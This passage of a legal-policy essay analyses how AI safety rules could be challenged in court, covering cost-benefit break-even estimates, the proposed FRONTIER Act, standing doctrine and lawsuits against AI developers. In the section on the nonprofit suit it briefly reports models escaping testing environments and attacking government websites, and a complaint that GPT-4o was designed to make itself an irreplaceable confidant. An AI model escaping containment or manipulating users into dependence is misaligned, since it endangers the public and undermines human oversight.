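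The share of risk the rule removes is just as uncertain as the loss. If the rule removes 1% of the risk rather than half, the probability needed in the million-death case rises to 1 in 650. For the $1 billion loss, a rule that removes less than 20% of the risk cannot pay for itself even if the disaster is certain to happen every year.

In 2017 the D.C. Circuit considered a similar calculation when it upheld a rule on airport body scanners. The Transportation Security Administration had worked out how often the scanners would need to prevent an attack to justify their cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, one of the challengers, argued that the agency had neglected the extra road deaths among travelers put off flying. But terrorists had already attacked airliners many times, so the agency could use past attacks to judge what another might do and how often one might occur. An AI office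 would have to defend an estimate of a million deaths without any such history.

In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a tighter workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the Labor Department had not shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. In the leading opinion, Justice Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly too small to count as significant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand large enough. He did not require an exact probability, and he let the agency make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them.

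A developer could make the risk in the last line of the table look tiny by averaging it. A 1-in-32,500 chance of a million deaths is about 31 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 11 million for each American. The agency would answer that averaging obscures how a catastrophe differs from other risks, because the deaths would happen all at once and the country may not recover. Both descriptions are correct, and a judge has no obvious legal rule for choosing between them.

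A judge can check whether the agency gave reasons for the loss it assumed. If it picked a loss only because it was large enough to justify the rule, the calculation proves nothing, because the same method would justify almost any rule. For example, if the assumed loss were the death of every American, the $200 million rule would break even at a yearly probability of only about 1 in 11 million. The agency would be in a stronger position if it showed several sizes of disaster, described a plausible route to each, and explained why experts think the probability is above the break-even point. If it left out the small disasters, challengers could argue that it had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

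### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a particular model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order is not a rule, so it needs neither public comment nor a cost-benefit analysis for OIRA. The Secretary would act in two stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
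- A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, and the Secretary has five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. After that, the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

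The burden of proof protects the developer less because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, also runs the hearing. Only constitutional claims can go to court before a final order. To overturn a final order, a developer must persuade the federal district court in Washington that the order is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes.

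This part of the bill does not require the Secretary to consider what an order would cost. A developer could still use the argument that MetLife used to overturn its designation as a systemic risk, and claim that no reasonable official would halt a valuable product without considering the cost. The Secretary would answer that Congress chose imminent danger as the test and did not use the word "appropriate". The Secretary's argument seems stronger, although a judge might expect an explanation of why a narrower restriction would not be enough.

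The bill would also give developers a more specific ground for challenging an order. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, and the assessment must apply those methods. Publishing good methods would therefore make the process more predictable, but it would also create new grounds for striking down an order. The SEC similarly had to defend an analysis of annuities that it said it had never needed to do.

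Developers would gain most from a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any such restriction imposed in another way, without having to show that its model is safe.

### What would weaken a challenge

Courts defer most to agencies on scientific predictions that no one can yet test. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided in the same month as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court upheld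 looser limits on media ownership despite sparse data, and added that the APA does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies.

These precedents would help an AI office, but both involved established regulators that were permitting something rather than restricting it. An Under Secretary with a few months in the job and hardly any technical staff could not claim much special expertise, and even a deferential court would not excuse contradictory forecasts or unanswered comments.

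Developers' own warnings could make up for some of the missing evidence. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about 1.4% a year, which is hundreds of times the break-even probability for a million deaths.

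A court would be right not to treat that number as data, because Amodei did not define the outcome, give a period or say how much of the risk a federal rule could remove. A company could also reply that its leaders were talking about future systems. The statements are better evidence that the danger is foreseeable than of how large it is. A developer's published test results would be more useful, because a company that has reported a dangerous capability in its own model can hardly call the risk imaginary. The office would have to put this evidence into the record before issuing the rule, and developers may become more guarded once they see their words quoted there.

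Some developers may not want to sue. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before the California legislature passed it. A developer that supports a federal rule could join the lawsuit on the government's side, but it could help more by giving the office its real compliance costs while the office is still drafting the rule. Because the industry has few large companies, one firm's figures might be enough to show that a trade association's estimate is exaggerated.

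But a trade association needs only one injured member to sue. Developers that did not support the rule could fund the case, and a company that liked the statute might still object to how the Under Secretary carried it out. A court also would not treat a large developer's support as proof that a rule is worthwhile, since the company may find compliance easier than its smaller rivals do.

### Who decides what the words mean

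Judges' deference to an agency's predictions does not extend to the meaning of a statute. They have decided that for themselves since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court overturned the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by using the word "appropriate", and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and explained its decision.

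The FRONTIER Act would raise several such questions, including whether developers would have to obey the minimum requirements at all. Rep. Trahan's office says the published frameworks must conform to them. But section 4 of the U.S. House text, which creates the duty to publish a framework and the penalties for breaking it, lists what the framework must contain and never mentions the Under Secretary's rules. A developer could argue that breaking those rules carries no penalty. The government would answer that Congress would not order an official to write minimum requirements that nobody had to meet, and the government's reading is probably the better one. Before 2024, the Under Secretary could have adopted that reading and expected a court to accept it if it was reasonable. Now the Under Secretary would have to persuade the court that it is the best reading.

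The clause on state law would bar states from adopting or enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but "new" might mean only laws passed after the federal one. If a court agreed with the sponsors, the act would replace three statutes that need no cost-benefit record with a system that depends partly on rules that need one. If a court then struck down those rules, the state laws would remain preempted, because the preemption comes from the act itself. The duties in section 4 would survive, so large developers would still have to publish a framework and follow it, but they would choose their own risk thresholds.

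## What the public could use against an AI deployment

A developer that sues over a safety rule can ask a court to review the government's reasons, but someone who objects to the release of an AI model usually has no official reasons to challenge. The APA applies to federal agencies, not to a company releasing its own model. The company does not have to publish a proposal, answer comments or compile a rulemaking record that a court could review for arbitrary reasoning.

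A developer might assume heavy use of a new model when it forecasts revenue, but light use when it estimates how many people will misuse it. A court struck down the SEC's proxy rule partly because of a similar inconsistency, but no court could cancel a model's release for that reason. A careless internal estimate is not unlawful in itself, though investors or customers might sue for fraud if the developer misled them.

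### Asking an agency to step in

People who fear a product can ask a regulator to act against it, but they can rarely force the regulator to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs in lethal injections that were not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that a court can order an agency to act only if the law requires a specific action. Congress has not required any agency to write safety rules for frontier models, so a court has no such duty to enforce.

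The public is better placed to challenge an AI deployment when a government body uses the AI, because an argument based on lack of public notice works only against a government. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get, and many of them lost hours. A state judge barred the program in 2018 because officials had not given proper public notice of the change.

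The National Environmental Policy Act is probably the closest thing the public has to an economic-analysis requirement. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major actions, such as licensing a dam, and environmental groups have delayed many projects by finding gaps in the studies. A company can release a model without a federal license, so the act does not apply. The act has also become a weaker tool for challengers. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on what a study covers and said that a flawed study does not necessarily justify canceling the project. The D.C. Circuit showed the SEC much less deference in *Business Roundtable*.

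### Standing

Even when an agency has acted, a challenger in federal court needs standing. The leading case is *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Interior Department had decided that agencies funding projects abroad did not have to consult it about endangered species. Two members of an environmental group had traveled to see crocodiles in Egypt and elephants in Sri Lanka, and said they hoped to go back but had no definite plans. Justice Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that such "some day" intentions were not enough, because an injury must be concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent.

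Scalia also explained why companies rarely have trouble establishing standing. There is usually little doubt that a regulation injures the party it regulates and that canceling it would help. Standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish for someone who complains that the government has regulated somebody else too little. Pan found in one sentence that the window-blind manufacturers had standing. The Consumer Federation of America and its allies took part in that case only as friends of the court.

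Companies that a rule affects indirectly can often sue too. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged federal approval of California's vehicle emission standards, which applied to carmakers. The Supreme Court let them sue because the standards would predictably reduce gasoline sales. Justice Jackson dissented, warning that the decision would feed a perception that moneyed interests get into court more easily than ordinary citizens. The majority rejected that criticism.

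An AI catastrophe that has not happened is a difficult injury to prove under *Lujan* because nobody can say when it would occur or whom it would hurt. A widely shared injury can still be concrete, so the number of people exposed does not rule out standing, but it does not make the injury more imminent.

In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a consumer group challenged a federal standard for dashboard warnings of low tire pressure. The standard gave the system up to 20 minutes to detect a problem and did not guarantee that it would work with replacement tires. The group argued that this would increase its members' risk of crashes. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that the group had to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. The court let the group submit more evidence, but in 2008 it found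 the group's statistics inadequate and dismissed the case.

Kavanaugh worried that if any increase in risk were enough to sue, anyone could challenge almost any rule, because almost every rule slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk. Judges would then be supervising the whole government. That concern is serious, but the test is hard to apply to a rare disaster.

The $200 million AI rule breaks even when the yearly chance of a million deaths is 1 in 32,500. At that level, each American's risk of dying is about 1 in 11 million a year, or roughly 1 in 150,000 over 75 years. The rule would halve that lifetime risk, a reduction of about 1 in 300,000. The D.C. Circuit had accepted a figure not much larger in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a case about a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The lifetime risk of skin cancer from the EPA's decision was about 1 in 200,000,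 so two to four of the NRDC's nearly 500,000 members could expect to fall ill.

A group of the same size worried about AI could expect one or two extra deaths among its members without the rule. Skin cancers would occur steadily, so some member was very likely to get one, but the AI disaster would probably never happen, and if it did, about 1,500 members would die at once. The chance of that over 75 years is about 0.2%, which a judge could easily find too small to be a "substantial probability". An agency could therefore use the 0.2% figure to justify a rule, while the people at risk might be unable to use it to sue over the lack of one. They would also have to prove the figure, and no one has a reliable estimate.

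Massachusetts overcame part of this problem in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after the agency refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court gave Massachusetts's claim special consideration because it was a state, and found that rising seas were already submerging its coastal land. Justice Stevens added that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". A state could quote that line in a case about AI, but its claim would be stronger if it could also show a present loss, such as the cost of repairing a hacked state computer system.

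In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had no standing to challenge decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. None of them prescribed the drug. Kavanaugh, by then a justice, wrote that the doctors' predictions of harm to themselves depended on too many uncertain steps. The associations also pointed to money they had spent studying the drug and campaigning against the decisions, but he answered that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". An AI safety group that pays for research on a dangerous model would not gain standing in federal court from that spending either. Kavanaugh accepted that sometimes nobody may have standing to challenge a government decision, and that people must then turn to elected officials.

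### Wins against weak rules

Once an agency has issued a rule, the public can challenge the rule's economic analysis, just as a company can. Public Citizen won this way in *Public Citizen v. Mineta* (2003), four years before it lost its tire case in Washington. In 2000, after defective Firestone tires had caused many deaths, Congress ordered the Transportation Department to require warnings when tires are badly underinflated.

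Carmakers could put a pressure sensor in each tire, or use the wheel-speed sensors that many cars already had for anti-lock brakes. The second method was cheaper, but it works by comparing wheels with one another, so it can't detect when all four tires slowly lose air together, which is common. After OIRA objected to a stricter draft, the department allowed either system for the first few years. The Second Circuit struck down the rule because Congress had required a system that could monitor all four tires, and the department had not justified accepting a less effective one to save carmakers money. The department replaced the rule with the 2005 standard that Public Citizen later challenged without success.

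In *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004), Public Citizen and two organizations that campaign against tired truckers challenged a rule that raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11. The D.C. Circuit canceled the rule because the agency had not considered its effect on drivers' health, as the statute required. Judge Sentelle also doubted the cost-benefit analysis, which assumed that a trucker who had already driven for ten hours was no more likely to crash than one who had spent those hours resting. The agency had also declined to require electronic recorders, which make it harder to falsify driving hours, without properly estimating their costs and benefits. Congress then kept the canceled rule in force while the agency wrote a new one, which also set the limit at 11 hours.

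The plaintiffs in *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), the fuel-economy case, won a more lasting victory. The Ninth Circuit rejected the agency's zero value for cutting carbon dioxide emissions, partly because the agency had put dollar values on other uncertain effects, and told it to write new standards as quickly as possible. The decision also pushed the government to agree on a dollar value for carbon emissions, which agencies used in many later rules. The central estimate in 2010 was $21 per ton.

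In all three cases, Congress had already ordered the agency to regulate, so challengers had a rule to contest and a statute to compare it with. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Under Secretary issued a weak rule on safety frameworks, a public-interest group could use the same arguments. For example, the rule would have to address every framework element listed in the act, so omitting one would be an error like the one in *Mineta*. A group could also ask a court to enforce the 180-day deadline. In either case, the group would still need a member with standing, and the tire case shows that a real but small safety loss may not be enough for standing.

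### The suit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

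The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs base a claim on violations of other laws. The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. The practices they challenge include letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They cite executives' warnings and recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and attacked government websites.

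The plaintiffs plead as their injury that they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threats from these models. After *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a federal judge would probably reject that. But federal standing rules do not bind state courts, and California's rule is more generous on this point. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. The doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours. If the developers moved the case to federal court and the judge found no standing, the judge would have to send it back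 to state court rather than dismiss it.

Getting into court is therefore easier for these plaintiffs than winning. A judge can use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that a company only "proposes" to engage in, so the nonprofits do not have to wait for a catastrophe. But a private plaintiff who sues over a public nuisance normally has to show a special injury that the rest of the public does not share, which is hard to show when the claim is that everyone is in danger. The developers can also argue that future models are too uncertain to be a nuisance now. California judges may decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to decide complex economic policy, and whether to stop frontier AI research seems to be such a question. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that some lawyers doubt anyone can sue over an existential risk before disaster strikes.

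*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and that the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny reports that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response in court and no judge had ruled.

### How the suit compares with a rule challenge

Public Citizen and its allies have a much harder task than the window-blind manufacturers had:

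| | Manufacturers against the blind rule | Nonprofits against AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for suing | The rule regulated their members | They diverted resources to counter the threat |
| What they must prove | A serious flaw in the agency's procedure or reasoning | An unlawful or unfair practice, and a need for an order |
| Evidence available at the start | A published rule, analysis and comments | Public statements, reported incidents and whatever the companies have disclosed |
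| Remedy | Cancellation of the rule | An order against each developer |

The manufacturers won because of the Commission's mistakes and never had to prove that corded blinds were safe. If the nonprofits found equally bad mistakes in a developer's own risk assessment, they would have useful evidence but would still have to prove that the developer's conduct was unlawful or unfair. Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its usefulness against its harm. This is a kind of cost-benefit test for private conduct, but the plaintiff has to supply the evidence.

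The nonprofits could eventually obtain more documents than a company challenging a rule, which normally has only the rulemaking record. In a civil suit that survives the first motions to dismiss, plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results and question executives under oath. That could show in detail what the companies knew about the dangers, though a judge would probably keep much of it confidential. The disadvantage is that the evidence can arrive late. The Commission had to publish its important evidence before it could finish the window-blind rule, while a developer can release several models before it hands over any emails.

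The difference in remedies is larger. In the blind case, a stay kept the old law in place, and the final judgment needed no supervision. A judge who wanted to freeze frontier AI would have to define which models and kinds of research the order covered, then decide whether later work complied. California law also generally requires a private plaintiff who wins a temporary order to post security for the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze cost five developers $1 billion a month, a judge might demand more than any nonprofit could raise. The law exempts public bodies.

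Developers can fairly reply that freezing a deployment would do far more than cancelling a rule, because it would stop lawful businesses and take useful products away from people who are not in court, so a judge should demand strong proof first. But an order that delays a safety rule can also hurt people outside the case, yet a company seeking one does not have to prove that the danger is small. It mainly has to show that it will probably win, that it will be harmed in the meantime, and that the harm to others and the public does not outweigh its own.

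### Damages suits and state attorneys general

People whom an AI product has already hurt have little trouble establishing standing to sue. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user who nearly died alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep people talking and to present itself as an irreplaceable confidant. OpenAI can dispute the facts and whether GPT-4o caused the harm, but it can hardly argue that nearly dying is not an injury.

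A damages suit can also put the burden of weighing costs and benefits on the company. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man was hurt operating a loader. The California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is probably the closest existing law comes to requiring economic analysis from a private company. Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product, although a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

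The burden shifts only after someone is hurt. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful, but it has less effect for the largest disasters. No developer could pay anything close to the $13 trillion loss in the million-death example. A company that would go bankrupt at a small fraction of that sum has no financial reason to guard against the rest of the loss. It can also be very hard to trace a disaster such as an engineered disease to one model.

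State attorneys general can ask for broader orders, and under many consumer protection laws they do not have to show that the state lost money. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs calls ChatGPT a dangerous public nuisance and accuses the company of deceptive practices. It wants a court to order OpenAI, among other things, to stop collecting minors' data without notice, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a page from the privacy group EPIC. Eight more states sued the company in October.

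These cases begin with harm that has already happened, such as advice on self-harm, but some of the orders the states want would restrict future AI development. In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. The eight states want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Claims Journal reports that after Florida filed its motion, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No judge had ordered the pause, and it is unclear how much the motion influenced it.

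An attorney general's case may therefore be the public's best way to challenge an AI deployment before a disaster. But the attorney general decides whether to bring the case and when to settle, and people who want a stricter outcome usually have no say.

### What the FRONTIER Act would give outsiders

The FRONTIER Act would require a comparison of a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed private verifier to make the comparison and report at least every six months.

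The comparison leaves out much of what the public might care about. The deaths or damage that make a risk catastrophic must come from a single incident. If 500 people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, none of those deaths would count. The comparison also doesn't depend on who gains and who loses. A model that brought its owner and users $50 billion in benefits while exposing other people to an expected loss of $49 billion would pass.

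A developer could also release a model before any verifier had assessed it. The Under Secretary could take up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its license. With the time needed for licensing and the six months allowed for a first report, the earliest required report could be more than two years away.

If the verifier found a model's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would have another week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for a developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or fails to report. It sets no fine for failing the benefit-risk test. The Under Secretary's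 licensing rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, which might close part of that gap. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier works for the developer that chose it, but it has some reason to be strict, because it must be independent of the AI industry and can lose its license if models it verified turn out to fail the test. The bill forbids a developer to tie its annual compliance auditor's pay to the results, but it has no such ban for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. People hurt in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct, rather than just negligence, by clear and convincing evidence.

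Outsiders would see part of the verifier's work. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify whatever it removed. It could remove trade secrets and details of its security and "risk-prevention mechanisms", among other things. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how to get around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But a group checking whether the benefits outweighed the risks might find the important steps redacted.

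Only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could start a review of the redactions. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act. The window-blind manufacturers, by contrast, used that act to get some of the Commission's incident reports. The exemption does not mention state public-records laws, so someone might try using those to request a report from a state attorney general who had received it, though they have exemptions too.

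Other provisions would help the public more. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a new model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer could not knowingly make false statements in that report and would have to give people a way to contact it. Members of the public could report serious safety incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public.

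Outsiders could not themselves enforce any of these duties against a developer. The bill gives that power to the US attorney general and to participating state attorneys general. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), federal courts have refused to create a private right to sue under a statute unless Congress intended one. This bill expressly creates such rights elsewhere, including one for a developer against unauthorized federal restrictions on its model, and a judge could take that as evidence that Congress did not intend one here.

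The rules for emergency orders have the same imbalance. Only a developer may ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must decide on that application within 14 days. No provision lets an outsider ask for an order. Anyone could write to the Secretary, but the Secretary would not have to reply, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* a court would probably refuse to review a decision to do nothing. Outsiders might not know that a temporary order existed, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order.

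The bill leaves outsiders some access to court. It sends "any civil action" for review of an emergency order to the federal district court in Washington and does not limit who may bring one. Someone injured by an order could probably sue under the APA. A business that had built its service on a suspended model would have an obvious financial injury. A person who thought the order too weak would have to show an increased risk of harm, as in the tire case.

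Winning might also be useless to that person, because the bill lets the court set aside, limit or suspend a final order but not make one stricter. Challenging a decision to lift an order makes more sense, because the Secretary must explain that decision in writing and a court could find the explanation arbitrary. But the order's 90 days would probably run out before the case ended.

The bill would still allow most state lawsuits because it preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. The Unfair Competition Law is one of these, so the November suit could probably continue. OpenAI might have a better argument against Florida's request for outside oversight, which resembles the audits and verification that the bill reserves to the federal government. Florida would answer that it is enforcing an ordinary consumer protection law.

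## Ways to write the law that change who carries the burden

Congress could write an AI safety law that gives the public more rights than the FRONTIER Act does. It has already tried several other designs in laws on baby products, chemicals, drugs and nuclear reactors. Some make it harder for a company to defeat a safety measure, and others make it easier for the public to demand one. These designs usually also make a bad rule harder to remove.

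### Infant products without cost findings

The requirement for cost findings that defeated the window-blind rule dates from 1981. After a wave of toy recalls in 2007, Congress exempted some products from it. Section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to set standards for "durable infant or toddler products" such as cribs and strollers. The Commission examines any voluntary standard, then adopts substantially the same one, or a stricter one if it decides that this would further reduce the risk of injury. Congress told it to cover at least two product categories every six months until it had covered them all.

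Finnbin, a company that sold baby boxes (cardboard boxes with a small mattress), challenged a 2021 rule under this system in court. The rule required the boxes to have a firm stand, but none of the Commission's more than 150 incident reports involved a baby box. Katsas (2022), in *Finnbin, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the Commission could rely on dangers common to many designs, since any flat-bottomed product can tip over on a sofa. The lack of reports proved very little because fewer than 1% of households with newborns bought baby boxes. Finnbin cited two cases in which other courts had faulted the Commission for imprecise injury data. Katsas answered that the rules in those cases, unlike this one, needed a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

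An AI office with a similar statute could use an incident involving one company's model as evidence for regulating another company's similar model.

Removing the cost findings did less for speed. Aiken (2019), in *When Benefit-Cost Analysis Becomes Optional*, found that the Commission stopped doing the analysis because it expected to finish rules faster, and that the results were mixed. Three of the Commission's rules illustrate this:

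| Rule | Cost findings required? | Time from proposal to final rule | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant sleep products (2021) | No | More than four years, including a second proposal | Upheld |
| Custom window blinds (2022) | Yes | Almost 11 months | Canceled |
| Infant support cushions (2024) | No | Under 10 months | Upheld |

The cushion rule took only about a month less than the blind rule, though these dates leave out the work before each proposal. The two rules differed more in court. In *Heroes Technology (US) LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the cushion rule and repeated that the APA does not generally require an agency to produce empirical evidence. The Commission had considered running a public education campaign and waiting for the industry to write its own standard. It explained in a few sentences why neither would be enough,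 and the court accepted the explanation.

The main argument against this design is Aiken's other finding, that many of the rules issued under the 2008 law imposed large costs for what looked like negligible benefits, and that the Commission would probably not have proposed them under the old law. Aiken used to supervise the Commission's economists, and so knew their work well but was also judging a decision to stop using it. A Commission member makes the opposite case in CPSC's *Somebody Always Pays*, arguing that cost-benefit analyses give more weight to short-term costs, which are easy to calculate, and almost never account for costs falling once a rule takes effect.

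The cushion rule would probably have passed a cost-benefit test. The Commission counted 17 deaths involving these cushions in 2020 and at least 17 more in 2021. At the $10.5 million per statistical life that it used for its blind rule, preventing a fifth of 17 deaths is worth about $36 million a year, more than that rule's estimated benefits. But without an official analysis, parents and manufacturers cannot easily tell a rule like this from the ones Aiken criticizes, and they have no estimate of what families lose when a product disappears. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Paternalism and Product Safety* complains about that loss in the case of the Podster, an infant lounger that the Commission's lawyers wanted recalled. The foundation, which litigates against regulation, says that the maker sold 180,000 of them and that proper use never hurt anyone. The qualification "proper use" matters because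 the Commission worries about babies who fall asleep on such products.

Congress could instead require the analysis but stop courts from canceling a rule because the analysis is flawed. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 does roughly this for the cost-benefit statements it requires with expensive rules. The public would still get the numbers, but the agency would face much less pressure to get them right. The SEC, for example, improved its analyses after it lost in court.

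### Judging the risk before the cost

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the EPA had lost its first asbestos ban. The EPA must now review chemicals already in use and decide, without considering cost, whether they pose an unreasonable risk. If they do, it must restrict them, and it considers costs and benefits only when choosing among measures that would remove the risk. It no longer has to prove that its choice is the least burdensome. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) describes the resulting restrictions as a new type of regulation.

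The EPA issued its second asbestos ban under this law in March 2024. The ban covers chrysotile, the only type companies still import, and ends uses such as sheet gaskets, replacement brakes and diaphragms in some chlorine plants. Companies have several months to several years to stop, depending on the use.

Chemical industry associations sued because they thought the ban went too far. The United Steelworkers wanted interim protection for more of the workers who handle asbestos gaskets, and a coalition of health groups and firefighters wanted the EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos. In June 2025 the EPA, under new leadership, asked the court to pause the case for six months while it reassessed the rule, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Section 6 Risk Management Rule (RMR) Litigation* (2025). The EPA dropped the reassessment a month later. At the argument in June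 2026, a government lawyer told the judges that if the EPA couldn't ban asbestos, it was unclear what it could ever ban, according to ADAO (2026), one of the health groups in the case.

On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, which had struck down the first asbestos ban under the Act, dismissed every challenge to the new one. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held that no challenger had properly shown standing, so the court never decided whether the EPA had justified the ban. The ban remains in force and, according to Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

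Both sides lost on standing, but industry's mistake is much easier to fix. The industry associations had written only one sentence about standing and had not shown which companies were members when they sued. Next time they can file a membership list and a few affidavits with their opening brief. The firefighters filed their evidence on time, including federal data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, at twice the general rate, but the court still called their claim of increased risk conjecture.

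Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, another panel of the same court had reached the merits of a similar rule and canceled it. The EPA's 2024 rule banned 40 of 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent, and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. For those, it limited workers' average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under the Labor Department's existing rule. The court also rejected the Sierra Club's petition for stricter limits.

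The main faults were in the EPA's evidence of risk. Jones (2026) explains in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* that the EPA had made one finding for the whole chemical, when the Act required a finding for each use. The court also found too little evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment, and it had rejected a similar assumption in the 1991 asbestos case.

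The EPA could have avoided part of this by keeping its earlier findings. In 2020 it found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026). It later replaced those findings with the single one that the court rejected.

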